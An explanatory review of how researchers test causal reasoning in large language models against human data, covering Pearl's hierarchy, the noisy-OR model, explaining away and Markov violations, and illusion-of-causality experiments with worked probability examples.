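# Causal reasoning in large language models, tested with experiments from cognitive science

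## What causal reasoning is and how psychologists test it

Causal reasoning means using knowledge about causes and effects to predict events, explain them and decide what to do. Psychologists have studied it for decades, often by teaching people a small system of causes and asking what follows from it. Since about 2022, researchers have run the same experiments on large language models, which are neural networks trained to predict text and usually trained further to follow instructions. People already ask these models legal and medical questions, where it can matter, for example, whether a treatment cures patients or is only correlated with recovery.

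### Observing, intervening and imagining otherwise

In the standard example, the mercury in a barometer falls when air pressure drops, and a storm arrives shortly afterwards. *Probabilistic Causation* (1997), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, takes the example from a 1969 work by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and uses it against the idea that one event causes another if the second regularly follows the first. Someone who sees the mercury fall is right to expect a storm, but someone who pushes it down by hand is not. Someone looking back on yesterday's storm should conclude that it would have come even if the mercury had stayed up.

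The computer scientist Judea Pearl ranks these questions as three levels: association (what is observed), intervention (setting a variable from outside) and counterfactual (what would have happened had something been different).

A numerical example shows how much the answers can differ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* describes a case with the same causal structure, in which a potassium deficiency leads a woman both to eat bananas and to suffer migraines. Applied to the weather, its probabilities mean that pressure is low on 20 days in 100. The mercury falls on 90% of low-pressure days and 10% of other days, and storms occur at the same rates. The mercury then falls on 26 days in 100, and pressure is low on 18 of those, so the probability of a storm after an observed fall is 18/26 × 0.9 + 8/26 × 0.1, or about 0.65. If the mercury stays up, the probability is about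 0.12.

Suppose someone fixes the mercury in place each morning. Its position no longer carries any information about the pressure, so the probability of a storm is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26, whether the mercury is fixed high or low. For the counterfactual, take a day on which the mercury fell and a storm came. If someone had held the mercury up that day, the storm would still have come, with probability 1, because its causes would not have changed. The probability of a storm with a high column of mercury is therefore 0.12 when the column is only observed, 0.26 when someone fixes it there, and 1 in the counterfactual case.

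The second and third levels are easy to confuse because both involve changing something, but evidence plays a different role in each. If a doctor treats a patient and she fails to recover, the probability that she recovered is trivially zero. But if we know only that a patient failed to recover, the probability that she would have recovered with treatment may be above zero. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, any estimate of that probability has to account for her failure to recover, which may be a sign of a weak immune system.

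A causal model that can answer counterfactual questions can also answer the other two kinds. But Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) proved in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* that answers at one level almost never settle the questions at the level above.

People can nevertheless use observations to predict the effects of interventions when they know how the causes are arranged. Waldmann and Hagmayer (2005), in *Seeing Versus Doing*, count this ability among the hallmarks of true causal reasoning, and tested it in four experiments. In one system, substance P in an animal's blood raises the levels of substances H and X, and X raises S. P is high in half the animals, and every link always works. An animal with high H must therefore have high P, and so high S. But if an experimenter raises H by inoculation, the high H is not evidence about P, and the probability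 that S is high is only 0.5. Participants learned from observations alone, yet their predictions for the two situations differed as the causal structure requires. A learner who knew only which substances occur together would have made the same prediction for both. To check that people were not simply changing their answer whenever they read about an intervention, Waldmann and Hagmayer also included a system in which H causes S through a chain. In that system, high H means high S whether H is observed or produced.

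### Causal graphs and their three basic shapes

A causal graph is a diagram in which arrows run from causes to their direct effects. Attach to each variable its probability given its direct causes, and the result is a causal Bayes net, from which one can compute the probability of any variable given any others. For the weather the whole calculation rests on one product:

P(pressure, mercury, storm) = P(pressure) × P(mercury | pressure) × P(storm | pressure)

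An intervention on the mercury deletes the arrow into it and replaces the middle term with the value chosen for the mercury. The other terms stay the same. Pearl calls this "graph surgery".

The arrows also determine which variables carry information about which others. Under the Markov condition, once a variable's direct causes are known, only its direct and indirect effects can give more information about it. Three variables connected by two arrows can form three shapes.

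| Shape | Example | What the graph implies |
|---|---|---|
| Chain, X → Y → Z | unprotected sex → HIV infection → AIDS | X and Z are related, but independent once Y is known |
| Common cause, X ← Y → Z | mercury ← air pressure → storm | X and Z are related, but independent once Y is known |
| Collider, C1 → E ← C2 | alcohol → headache ← flu | C1 and C2 are independent, but related once E is known |

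In *Probabilistic causal reasoning under time pressure*, Kolvoort, Fisher and colleagues (2024) taught people all three shapes (chain, common cause and collider) by showing them 32 cases of each. In the chain and common-cause cases, Z is present 62.5% of the time when X is present and 37.5% of the time when X is absent. Among the cases where Y is present, Z is present 75% of the time whether or not X is. In the collider cases, where two causes share an effect, the first cause is present half the time, with or without the second. But once we know the effect is present, learning that one cause is present makes the other less likely. In the paper's headache example, if a friend has a headache, hearing that they were drinking last night makes flu less likely. Psychologists call this explaining away.

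The chain and the common cause imply the same independence, so no amount of passive observation can distinguish them. An intervention can, because forcing X to change alters Z in the chain but not in the common cause. A collider implies a different pattern of independence, which is one reason it is so useful in experiments.

### Normative answers and human errors

*A Magic Act in Causal Reasoning* (Rehder, 2025) follows the usual procedure. Participants read about features of economies, such as low or normal interest rates and small or normal trade deficits. They are told that low interest rates cause small trade deficits because cheap borrowing lets firms invest in new technology and export low-cost goods. Then they see the state of one or two variables and rate the probability of another by moving a marker between 0% and 100%. The causal statements stay on the screen, so participants don't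 have to remember them. Kolvoort and colleagues also varied which values were causes, using high interest rates for some participants and low ones for others, to keep beliefs about real economies from biasing the results. Other experiments don't state the causal relationships and have people infer them, as with the blicket detector, a machine that responds only to certain objects.

Psychologists compare the ratings with a normative answer, the one that probability theory gives for the stated causal model. In an experiment in *Models of Variability in Probabilistic Causal Judgments*, one cause has two effects. When the cause is present, each effect has a probability of 0.80 whether the other effect is present, absent or unknown, so a good reasoner who knows the cause is present ignores one effect when judging the other. But a good reasoner uses both effects to infer the cause, which has a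 probability of 0.94 if both are present, 0.80 if one is present and the other unknown, and 0.50 if one is present and the other absent.

Some tasks have no single correct numerical answer. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (Dettki, Wu and Rehder, 2026) describes a collider in words without saying how common the causes are or how strongly they act. Probability theory still constrains how the ratings should relate to each other. For example, when the effect is unknown, the rating for one cause should not depend on whether the other is present.

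The second yardstick is a human baseline, the answers people gave to the same task. Dettki and colleagues use the answers of 48 New York University undergraduates whom Rehder and Michael Waldmann tested for a 2017 paper. A baseline depends on which participants the experimenters keep. Kolvoort and colleagues excluded 15 of their 41 participants because their answers were, on average, more than 18 percentage points from the normative answer, which is the average error someone would make by answering 50% every time. This rule is sensible for studying people who are trying, but it also makes the remaining sample more accurate than the full group.

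Kahneman and Tversky (1982), in *On the study of statistical intuitions*, compare studying errors to using illusions in vision research, because systematic mistakes often reveal the procedure behind a judgment. A score can hide that procedure, since two people can have the same average error when one guesses erratically and the other applies a wrong rule every time. When Kolvoort and colleagues gave participants less time, the participants' judgments became less accurate and drifted towards 50%. Two other well-known errors did not change, namely too little explaining away and Markov violations (treating variables as related when the graph makes them independent). A total score would have shown only the drop in accuracy, but the separate errors suggest that more than one process is at work. Rehder uses a theory of how people reason to predict the conditions under which an error should disappear.

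A departure from the normative answer is not always a mistake. Kahneman and Tversky warn that the participant may have misunderstood the question, or the investigator may have misunderstood the answer. A participant may also suspect that two effects share another cause that the experimenter never mentioned, and is then right to treat them as related even when the stated cause is known. Kahneman and Tversky also distinguish people who do not accept a rule from people who accept it but fail to apply it. They describe asking squash players whether the better player should prefer a game to 9 points or to 15. Most thought it made no difference. When told that flukes matter less in a longer game, nearly all immediately agreed that they had been wrong, so their first answers were a poor guide to what they understood.

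### Giving the experiment to a language model

To test a language model, researchers turn the experiment into a prompt, the text to which the model responds. Dettki and colleagues' prompts introduce the domain, state the causal relationships, report what has been observed and ask for a probability between 0 and 100. The model writes its reply piece by piece, drawing each piece from a set of more and less probable candidates, and a setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At zero, the setting Dettki and colleagues used, the model almost always takes the most probable candidate, so the same prompt yields nearly the same answer each time. In *Chain Versus Common Cause*, Keshmirian, Willig and colleagues collected 100 answers at each temperature from 0 to 2, in steps of 0.1, to see which setting came closest to the spread of human ratings. They caution that many answers from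 one model are not equivalent to one answer each from many people. Researchers also choose whether to ask for only the number or to let the model write out its reasoning first, which is known as chain-of-thought. This choice can change the answer, so a result applies to a model with a particular prompt and settings.

### Correct, humanlike, or remembered

There are three separate questions to ask about a language model's rating: whether it is correct, whether it resembles the ratings people give, and whether the model reached it by reasoning over the causal structure or by remembering text.

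Suppose, as in the earlier example, that each effect has a probability of 0.80 when its cause is present. A model is told that the cause is present and one effect is absent, then asked how likely the other effect is. The correct answer is 80, but people tend to give a lower rating because of the missing effect. An answer of 65 would therefore be a humanlike error, while 95 would be an error in the opposite direction. Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *CogBattery*, a comparison of language models with human data on 13 psychological tasks, that a model can reproduce the direction of a psychological effect found in people while making different errors. Showing that a model's answers shift in the same direction as people's is therefore not enough to establish that it "reasons like people".

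These numbers don't show where an answer came from. Philosophers have used the barometer example for over half a century, so a model that says pushing down the mercury won't bring on a storm may be repeating what it has read. It may have memorised the test item, the causal fact behind it or the published experiment. Researchers usually address this with an abstract version of the test, which replaces meaningful names with invented ones. Dettki and colleagues replaced interest rates and trade deficits with strings such as "u8jzPde0Ig", which a model can't have learned anything about from text.

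Failure on an abstract variant is harder to interpret than success, because people's reasoning also depends on content. Kahneman and Tversky describe a well-known puzzle in which most people cannot pick the right cards to turn over to check that every card with a vowel has an even number on the back. The same people easily check that every sealed letter has a five-cent stamp, which is formally the same problem. People can show this gap without having memorised the stamp problem, so a similar gap in a model does not prove memorisation. Asking for reasons does not reliably settle the question. When the psychologists Peter Wason and Jonathan Evans asked people to justify their choices of card, they judged the justifications to be rationalisations rather than the rules that had guided the choices. A model's chain-of-thought may also be a rationalisation.

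## Judging probabilities in a described causal system

Hanna Dettki and her colleagues have given Rehder and Waldmann's 2017 experiment to more than 20 language models. The 48 students in the original experiment made two systematic errors that most of the newer models do not make.

### The experiment

Rehder and Waldmann taught the students a collider, in which two independent causes share one effect. The cover story was about the weather, the economy or society. In the society story, high urbanisation causes high socio-economic mobility because big cities offer many opportunities. Low interest in religion also causes high mobility, because without religious morality people give in to greed and accumulate wealth. The students also learned that each cause can produce the effect on its own, as Dettki (2025) explains in the master's thesis *Reasoning Strategies and Robustness in Language Models*.

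Rehder and Waldmann chose fields that the students knew little about, so that earlier beliefs would not affect the answers. They also reversed some of the statements, so that other students read that high urbanisation causes low mobility. Neither the choice of story nor the reversals had a significant effect on the ratings.

After studying the story and taking a test on it, the students answered eleven questions in random order on a slider from 0 to 100. A diagram of the collider stayed on the screen. Three questions gave the state of both causes and asked about the effect. Two gave the state of one cause and asked about the other, without mentioning the effect. The remaining six gave the state of the effect and asked about one cause when the other was present, absent or unknown.

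Because the stories give no probabilities, one can judge the ratings only by how they fit together.

### What the answers should look like

The most widely used formula for such a system is the noisy-OR, according to Cruz, Hahn and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Away, Augmentation, and the Assumption of Independence*. It gives each cause a strength, m, which is the probability that the cause produces the effect when nothing else does. Another number, the leak b, is the probability that the effect occurs when both causes are absent. The leak stands for all the causes that nobody has mentioned. The effect is missing only if every possible source of it fails, so its probability is one minus the product of the probabilities of failure:

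P(E=1 | C1,C2) = 1 − (1 − b)(1 − m1)^C1 (1 − m2)^C2

C1 and C2 each equal 1 when its cause is present and 0 when it is absent, so an absent cause does not affect the product.

Suppose each cause is present half the time and has a strength of 0.8, and the leak is 0.1. The effect then has a probability of 0.1 with neither cause, 1 − 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.82 with one cause, and 1 − 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.964 with both.

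Suppose we learn that the effect has occurred. The four combinations of causes were equally likely beforehand, so we can weight each by how often the effect occurs with it. C1 is present in two of them, so its probability is (0.964 + 0.82) / (0.964 + 0.82 + 0.82 + 0.1), or about 0.66. If we also learn that C2 is present, only two combinations remain, and the probability of C1 falls to 0.964 / (0.964 + 0.82), or 0.54. If we learn instead that C2 is absent, C2 can't have caused the effect, and the probability of C1 rises to 0.82 / (0.82 + 0.1), or 0.89. The amount of explaining away is the difference between 0.89 and 0.54, which is 0.35.

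The table compares a system with these numbers to one with weaker causes and a larger leak. Both fit the cover stories equally well.

| Question | m = 0.8, b = 0.1 | m = 0.5, b = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Effect, with neither cause | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Effect, with one cause | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| Effect, with both causes | 0.96 | 0.85 |
| C1, if C2 is present (effect unknown) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| C1, if C2 is absent (effect unknown) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
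| C1, if the effect and C2 are present | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| C1, if the effect is present and C2 unknown | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| C1, if the effect is present and C2 absent | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| C1, if the effect is absent (C2 present, absent or unknown) | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| **Explaining away** | **0.35** | **0.09** |

The amount of explaining away depends heavily on the assumed numbers, but other features hold for any causal strengths and any leak. Adding a cause never makes the effect less likely, and when we know nothing about the effect, learning about one cause doesn't change the probability of the other. Cruz and colleagues point out that this independence also holds when we are certain the effect is absent, which is why the last three questions share a row.

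### The two human errors

The students correctly rated the effect as more likely when more causes were present, so they were using what they had read. But they also rated a cause as more likely when the other cause was present than when it was absent, although the two were independent. This is a Markov violation. Rehder notes that psychologists have found such violations in more than a dozen studies, with chains and common causes as well as colliders.

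The students also did little explaining away. *Causal Strengths and Leaky Beliefs* (Dettki, 2025) puts the amount at 0.09, or 9 points on the slider. That matches the right-hand column of the table, so it would be reasonable for a student who believed in weak causes and a large leak. Whether it is an error depends on the student's other answers. Rehder describes an experiment in which people did much less explaining away than implied by the causal Bayes net that best fitted their ratings for a collider.

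Cruz and colleagues looked for other explanations by asking 50 people about Ling fever, a fictional disease that several types of mosquito carry. They suggest people may assume that causes strengthen each other. If two infected bites are far more dangerous together than one alone, learning about one bite lowers the probability of another by less. People may also ignore a change in probability that is too small to matter to them. Either tendency could weaken explaining away, but neither accounts for the Markov violations, which appear when people know nothing about the effect.

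Zachary Davis and Rehder proposed that a single process, which they call the mutation sampler, produces both errors. Three variables that are each present or absent can form eight states. According to this theory, a reasoner imagines one state, moves from it to others, spends more time on the probable ones, and answers from a tally of the states visited rather than calculating with all eight. A long enough tally gives the correct probabilities. But people take only a few samples, and they start from a state that looks typical at a glance, with everything present or everything absent, so their tallies count those two states too often.

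A simplified calculation from the left-hand column of the table shows the consequences. It assumes that four-fifths of the tally follows the correct probabilities and that the two starting states receive an extra tenth each. The probability of C1 should be 0.50 whatever the state of C2, but it becomes 0.60 when C2 is present and 0.40 when C2 is absent, which is a Markov violation. The extra weight on "everything present" also raises the probability of C1 from 0.54 to 0.64 when the effect and C2 are both present. When the effect is present and C2 is absent, the probability stays at 0.89 because neither starting state fits that description. Explaining away therefore shrinks from 0.35 to 0.25.

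Rehder tested the theory on a case where it predicts that the violations will disappear. He described a system in which one variable causes two others, and both of those cause a fourth. When every cause made its effect more likely, participants committed the usual Markov violations. For other participants, he changed one of the four causal statements so that the cause prevented its effect, as in "High retirement savings prevent high job mobility." No state of the system then agrees with all four statements, so a reasoner has no typical state to start from. The violations disappeared. A general tendency to confuse correlation with causation would not obviously explain this, so the result makes it more plausible that the starting states cause the errors.

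### The first four language models

In *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?*, Dettki, Lake and colleagues (2025) gave the eleven questions to GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude-3-Opus and Gemini-Pro-1.5. They put one question in each prompt and asked for a number with no explanation.

All four models rated the effect as more likely when more causes were present. This was the only type of question on which GPT-3.5 gave sensible answers. It violated the Markov condition more than the students did, and it rated causes between 40 and 90 even when the effect was absent. The other three models correctly rated a cause at about 50 whether the other cause was present or absent.

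All the models had trouble with explaining away. In the worked example, the probability of C1 is 0.66 when only the effect is known, lower when C2 is also known to be present, and higher when C2 is known to be absent. The students' ratings moved slightly in both directions. Gemini's rating dropped clearly when the other cause was present, but rose by less than two points when it was absent. GPT-4o's rating rose sharply when the other cause was absent, but dropped only slightly when it was present.

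Claude's rating rose in both cases. The probability of C1 when C2 is unknown is a weighted average of its probabilities when C2 is present and when C2 is absent, so it cannot be lower than both. Claude's ratings therefore can't all have come from one consistent causal model, although its overall scores in the same study look respectable.

| | Rank correlation with people | Correlation with best-fitting causal Bayes net | Average error of that fit, in points | Chain length in the mutation sampler |
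|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | .770 | 11.8 | 3.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | .390 | .503 | 15.4 | 37.9 |
| Claude-3-Opus | .677 | .829 | 11.2 | 43.9 |
| GPT-4o | .658 | .879 | 9.9 | 26.0 |
| Gemini-Pro-1.5 | .763 | .877 | 10.2 | 38.6 |

The rank correlation measures whether a model and the students put the questions in the same order, from least to most likely, with 1 meaning the orders are identical. It is a poor test of whether a model shares human errors. For example, the two columns of probabilities in the noisy-OR table have a rank correlation of 0.93, although one contains about four times as much explaining away as the other. A high correlation shows little more than that a model understood the questions roughly as people did.

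For the next two columns, Dettki, Lake and colleagues fitted a causal Bayes net to each set of answers by adjusting its strengths, leak and base rates. A good fit means that the answers are consistent with one collider, but it doesn't mean that the numbers are right, since the stories give none. The answers from GPT-4o, Gemini and Claude all fitted better than people's did. Dettki, Lake and colleagues conclude that these models reasoned more accurately than people, if one accepts the causal Bayes net as the standard.

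Part of that advantage may come from the models' consistency. The researchers fitted a separate network to each student, and a student who moves a slider slightly too far adds noise that no network can reproduce. The models ran at a temperature of zero, which removes most random variation. In the later study, where Dettki and her colleagues fitted a network to the pooled human answers, people were nearly as consistent as the best models. The flat ratings for independent causes are therefore stronger evidence of better reasoning than the comparison of average errors, because random noise would not explain them.

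The last column gives the chain length from fitting the mutation sampler to the same answers. Chain length is the number of samples the imagined reasoner takes, and the starting states distort the answers more when the chain is short. The best fit was 3.7 samples for people and 26 or more for the models, so the starting states have much less influence in the models' fits.

Adding the sampler also improved the fit for people, even after a penalty for the extra parameter, but not for GPT-4o, Gemini or Claude. GPT-3.5 is harder to interpret because the sampler improved its fit considerably by the same measure, but only with a negative causal strength, which would mean that causes make their effects less likely. Its long chain is therefore not a sign of careful reasoning. GPT-4o's chain length of 26 means that its answers contain little of the bias that a short chain produces, not that it actually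 took 26 samples.

Dettki, Lake and colleagues had expected the models to use their knowledge of economics, weather and society, and so to treat one cause as stronger than the other. Allowing the two causes to have different strengths improved the fit only for GPT-3.5's judgments. The other models, like the students, seem to have relied on the description they were given.

### More than twenty models

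Dettki, Wu and Rehder then gave the same questions to more than 20 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Their study appeared in 2026 under two titles, *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* and *Are LLMs Biased Like Humans?*. They asked each question with and without chain-of-thought. They fitted the noisy-OR instead of the earlier study's formula. That formula had fitted the data better, but the noisy-OR makes the results easier to interpret because it separates the strength of the stated causes from the influence of everything else.

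Most of the models explained away more than people did and showed few Markov violations. Dettki's *Causal Strengths and Leaky Beliefs* reports on 30 entries, including GPT-5 models at different reasoning-effort settings. Some explaining away appeared in 27 entries, and 24 showed more than the students' 0.09. Eight showed Markov violations, defined as a difference of more than 5 points, when they answered without written reasoning. OpenAI's o3 showed no violations, and its explaining away was close to that of a system whose causes always work. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, showed a Markov violation and no explaining away.

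Chain-of-thought reasoning helped the weaker models most. It raised the rank correlation between Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite's answers and the students' by about 0.50, to 0.845. Gemini-2.5-Pro reached about the same level without it, and no model went much higher. Dettki's thesis attributes this ceiling to variation in the human answers. The students' own errors must also limit the correlation, because a model that doesn't make them will rank some questions differently.

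Chain-of-thought reasoning made some models' answers slightly worse. GPT-4o and o3-mini explained away a little less with it than without it, and Claude-3.5-Haiku's Markov violation grew.

To check how consistent each model was, Dettki, Wu and Rehder fitted a network to ten of the eleven questions and used it to predict the answers to the eleventh. They repeated this for every question and scored the predictions, with 1 being perfect. The students scored 0.937 and Gemini-2.5-Pro up to 0.99. When models used chain-of-thought instead of answering directly, the median score across all models rose only from 0.933 to 0.941, but the lowest score rose from 0.277 to 0.692.

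The models with strong explaining away and no Markov violations had fitted leaks of 0.1 or less and strengths between 0.75 and 0.99. The others had leaks between 0.15 and 0.62 and strengths between 0.25 and 0.82. A large leak and weak causes can produce weak explaining away, as in the right-hand column of the noisy-OR table, but they can't produce a Markov violation, because the causes are independent in the formula whatever the leak. A model with a Markov violation must be treating the causes as linked in some way that the fitted network leaves out.

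### Invented names and distracting text

Dettki, Wu and Rehder also tested versions of the original prompts and the abstract ones, which used random strings for names, with irrelevant text added. Some of this text was "lorem ipsum", mock Latin used as filler, and some came from a different cover story. For instance, one abstract prompt also explained that interest rates are what banks charge to lend money.

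The strongest models hardly changed. Gemini-2.5-Pro showed strong explaining away and almost no Markov violations in all eight combinations of names, added text and answer type. This is good evidence that it did not rely on facts about economies or cities, although it could still have learned the general pattern of such problems from text.

Other models were more sensitive, especially to irrelevant text. Dettki's thesis concludes that invented names had little effect on the models' reasoning, while irrelevant text made it worse and chain-of-thought reversed much of that decline. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite's answers varied widely between versions of the prompt when it answered directly, but much less when it reasoned first. Markov violations also became more common when the prompts contained irrelevant text.

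Dettki, Wu and Rehder report that even these violations were smaller than the human ones. But the students never saw the abstract or the distracting version, so this doesn't show that the models are less affected by distraction than people are.

### Stated causes and unmentioned ones

Dettki, Wu and Rehder argue that a model may explain away more than a person because most models follow the stated causal rule strictly, while people allow for causes that nobody has mentioned. They measure this strictness with an index, which is the average strength of the two causes minus the leak. The index equals 1 if the stated causes always work and nothing else ever produces the effect. It is 0.7 for the first column of the noisy-OR table and 0.1 for the second.

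Most models scored above the students, and Gemini-2.5-Pro and Gemini-2.5-Flash came close to 1. A smaller group scored below the students when answering directly, but roughly matched or slightly exceeded them with chain-of-thought.

A high index can be a weakness. A reasoner with an index of 1 would say that high social mobility is impossible in a society with normal urbanisation and normal interest in religion, even though other things could cause it in a real society. Dettki, Wu and Rehder warn that models that reason this way may fail where uncertainty is unavoidable.

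However, the prompts didn't specify whether to allow for other causes. A student could reasonably assume that mobility has many causes, and a model could reasonably treat the description as complete. Dettki and her colleagues acknowledge that this difference in interpretation could explain part of the gap. One could test this by telling some participants and models that nothing else affects mobility, and telling others that many other things do. If the models' leak rose when they were told about other causes, a sentence in the prompt would be enough to make them less strict. If it stayed near zero, the worry about real-world use would be more serious.

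The index may also reflect human caution. Kolvoort and colleagues list conservative inferences, meaning ratings too close to the middle of the scale, as a third common human error. Dettki, Lake and colleagues suggest that the students' slider, which started at 50, may also have pulled their answers toward the middle. The students' ratings spanned 66 points, compared with 95 for GPT-4o (100 in an earlier preprint).

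Even mild caution would lower the index considerably. Suppose a student's beliefs match the left-hand column of the noisy-OR table, but the student moves each rating a third of the way towards 50. The rating for the effect rises from 10 to 23 with neither cause present, and falls from 82 to 71 with one cause. One would infer a leak of 0.23 and a strength of 0.63 from those two answers. The index would fall from 0.7 to 0.4, and explaining away from 0.35 to 0.23, even though the student had not considered any unmentioned cause.

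Neither caution nor a leak explains the students' Markov violations, since both leave the ratings for two independent causes equal. An unmentioned cause could explain them only if it affected both of the stated causes. A student might think, for example, that wealth both draws people to cities and makes them less religious. But Rehder and Waldmann reversed some of the statements, so a specific belief like this should have linked the causes positively for some students and negatively for others. The reversals made no significant difference. The mutation sampler explains the violations more simply.

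The evidence that most of these models lack the two human errors is therefore stronger than the evidence about why. It is also narrow, because every comparison uses a collider and the same 48 students, and the newest models named in the results, such as GPT-5 and Gemini-2.5-Pro, date from 2025. Dettki, Lake and colleagues list chains, common causes, preventive causes and causes that work only in combination as structures still to be tested. Psychologists already have human data for many of these. Keshmirian and colleagues gave models chains and common causes, but asked how strong a single causal link was rather than how likely a variable was to be present.

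## Judging how strong a cause is

In the collider experiments, people and models read which causes produce an effect. In other experiments, they see individual cases, such as patients who did or did not take a drug, and judge how well the drug works. Three language models from 2024 rated drugs as effective in such a test even though patients recovered just as often without them. People often make the same mistake, so the mistake alone does not show that the models don't understand causes.

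### ΔP and causal power

Contingency is the difference between an effect's probability with the cause present and with it absent:

ΔP = P(effect | cause) − P(effect | no cause)

If 40 of 100 patients recover with a pill and 40 of 100 recover without it, ΔP is 0.40 − 0.40 = 0. A positive ΔP suggests that the pill helps, and a negative ΔP suggests that it does harm.

In 1997 the psychologist Patricia Cheng proposed another measure, causal power. For a cause that promotes its effect, the formula is:

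causal power = ΔP / (1 − P(effect | no cause))

For the same pill, this is 0 / (1 − 0.40) = 0. The two measures differ only when the pill makes a difference.

| Recover with the pill | Recover without it | ΔP | Causal power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 90 of 100 | 80 of 100 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

In the last row, 80 of the 100 patients would have recovered without the pill. The pill could help only the other 20, and it helped 10 of them, so its causal power is 0.50. Causal power is the strength m in the noisy-OR formula, where the leak is the recovery rate without the pill: 1 − 0.90 = (1 − 0.80)(1 − m). *Psychological and Normative Theories of Causal Power and the Probabilities of Causes* (2013) explains that for a cause that prevents its effect, Cheng divides −ΔP by P(effect | no cause).

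Neither measure is reliable if something else influences both the cause and the effect. In the barometer example, ΔP is 0.65 − 0.12 = 0.53, even though the mercury doesn't cause storms. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (2026) avoids this problem by defining ΔP in terms of interventions, whereas the psychologists who introduced it in 1965 used observed probabilities.

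### The illusion of causality in people

People's ratings of causal strength generally rise and fall with ΔP. But when ΔP is zero, people still tend to report that the cause has some effect. *Illusions of causality* (Matute, Blanco and colleagues, 2015) suggests that this illusion helps explain belief in homeopathy, since someone who takes a pill and happens to feel better may conclude that it worked. In the usual experiment, participants play a doctor, look through 20 to 100 patient records for a drug and rate the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100. The illusion is stronger when most patients recover or when most take the drug. Either way, participants see more patients who took the drug and got better.

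In *The tendency to stop collecting information is linked to illusions of causality*, Moreno-Fernández, Blanco and Matute (2021) invented a drug called Batatrim and a disease called Lindsay Syndrome. Of every nine patients, six took the drug, and four of them recovered. Two of the three who didn't take it also recovered, so the recovery rate was two-thirds in both groups. The 100 participants gave the drug an average rating of 43, and only 10 answered 0. In a second study with 61 students, the average was again 43, and two answered 0.

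To find out why, Barreiro, Del Carpio and colleagues (2025), in *Presentation format influences the strength of causal illusions*, asked 390 people to explain their ratings. Each had seen a table in which 18 of 24 patients recovered with a drug and 6 of 8 without it, 75% in each group. About a third of those whose explanations the researchers could classify had considered only the patients who took the drug, and their average rating was 72. Those who compared the two recovery rates gave an average rating of 24, and 39% of them answered 0. Some of the others had noticed that the rates were equal but thought they were being asked for the chance of recovery with the drug. Others worried about the small number of patients.

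### The same task for language models

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, generated 1,000 lists of 20 to 100 patients, all with zero contingency, and gave the lists to GPT-4o-Mini, Claude-3.5-Sonnet and Gemini-1.5-Pro. In the prompt, they gave the model the role of a doctor or medical researcher, listed whether each patient took the treatment and whether the patient recovered, and asked how effective the treatment was. The model had to answer with a number and no explanation. The scale had the same labels as the one for Batatrim: 0 is "non-effective", 50 is "quite effective" and 100 is "totally effective".

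Carro and colleagues count 0 as the correct answer. They gave each list to each model ten times at a temperature of 1. The table shows their results next to the human ratings of Batatrim.

| | Median rating | Average rating | Share of zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-Mini | 75.7 | 75.7 | 0% |
| Claude-3.5-Sonnet | 50 | 40.5 | 4.6% |
| Gemini-1.5-Pro | 45 | 33.1 | 20.5% |
| People, first Batatrim study | – | 43.3 | 10% |
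| People, second Batatrim study | – | 42.8 | 3% |

Some lists named established drugs such as paracetamol, some named alternative treatments such as acupuncture, and the rest used placeholders such as "Medicine Y" or invented names such as "Glimber". The models rated the placeholders and invented drugs no lower than the real treatments, and if anything slightly higher. The ratings were therefore not based just on recalled facts, such as that paracetamol reduces fever, though they may have reflected a general assumption that medicines work.

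Variable names mattered more in a pilot test in *The Illusion of Causality in LLMs* (Akiba, 2026). Given the same numbers, a language model reliably chose the correct causal structure when the variables had meaningful names, but often failed when they were labelled with codes. A model can get hints about the right structure from meaningful names, but they can't help it notice that a particular list of patients shows no benefit.

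### Do the models only repeat causal language?

Nearly everyone who rated Batatrim gave it a rating above 0, and two of the three models gave lower average ratings than those people did. Carro and colleagues take their findings to support the view that models reproduce causal language without understanding causality. But if a rating above 0 showed a lack of understanding, nearly all of those people would lack it too.

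This comparison is rough. The people saw one patient at a time and decided when to stop, and 46 of the 100 in the first study stopped after nine patients. The models received longer lists all at once. Such differences can affect ratings. Barreiro and colleagues found that people's average rating was 59 when they saw patients one by one, but 40 when they saw the same information as a tree diagram. Carro and colleagues chose not to use existing human data as a baseline for this reason, and they tested no people themselves.

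They also gave the models no positive or negative contingencies. Suppose one model rates a useless drug 50 and a very effective one 90. Its ratings are too high at the bottom of the scale, but it has used the patient records. Another model might rate both drugs 50, which would suggest that it ignored the difference between the groups. If the test included only useless drugs, both models would give ratings of 50, and we couldn't distinguish them.

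Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, tested GPT-4 on a much wider range of cases. They asked it to judge how strongly a protein affects whether a gene is active, varying how many DNA fragments had been exposed to the protein and how often the gene was active with and without it. GPT-4's judgments correlated with a Bayesian calculation from the same data at up to 0.86 for proteins that activate the gene and up to 0.79 for proteins that suppress it. GPT-4 therefore used the evidence in broadly the right way, which would not be expected of a model that only repeated causal phrases. However, its judgments were typically off by about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

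Carro and colleagues did not test GPT-4, so this does not show that the three models they tested can do the same. It does make other explanations for those models' high ratings worth considering, such as miscounting. The prompt allowed only a number as the answer, so a model had to tally up to 100 patients in four categories without writing anything down. Carro and colleagues expected the list format to make the task easy. They suggest trying chain-of-thought in future work, as Dettki and colleagues did with the collider questions.

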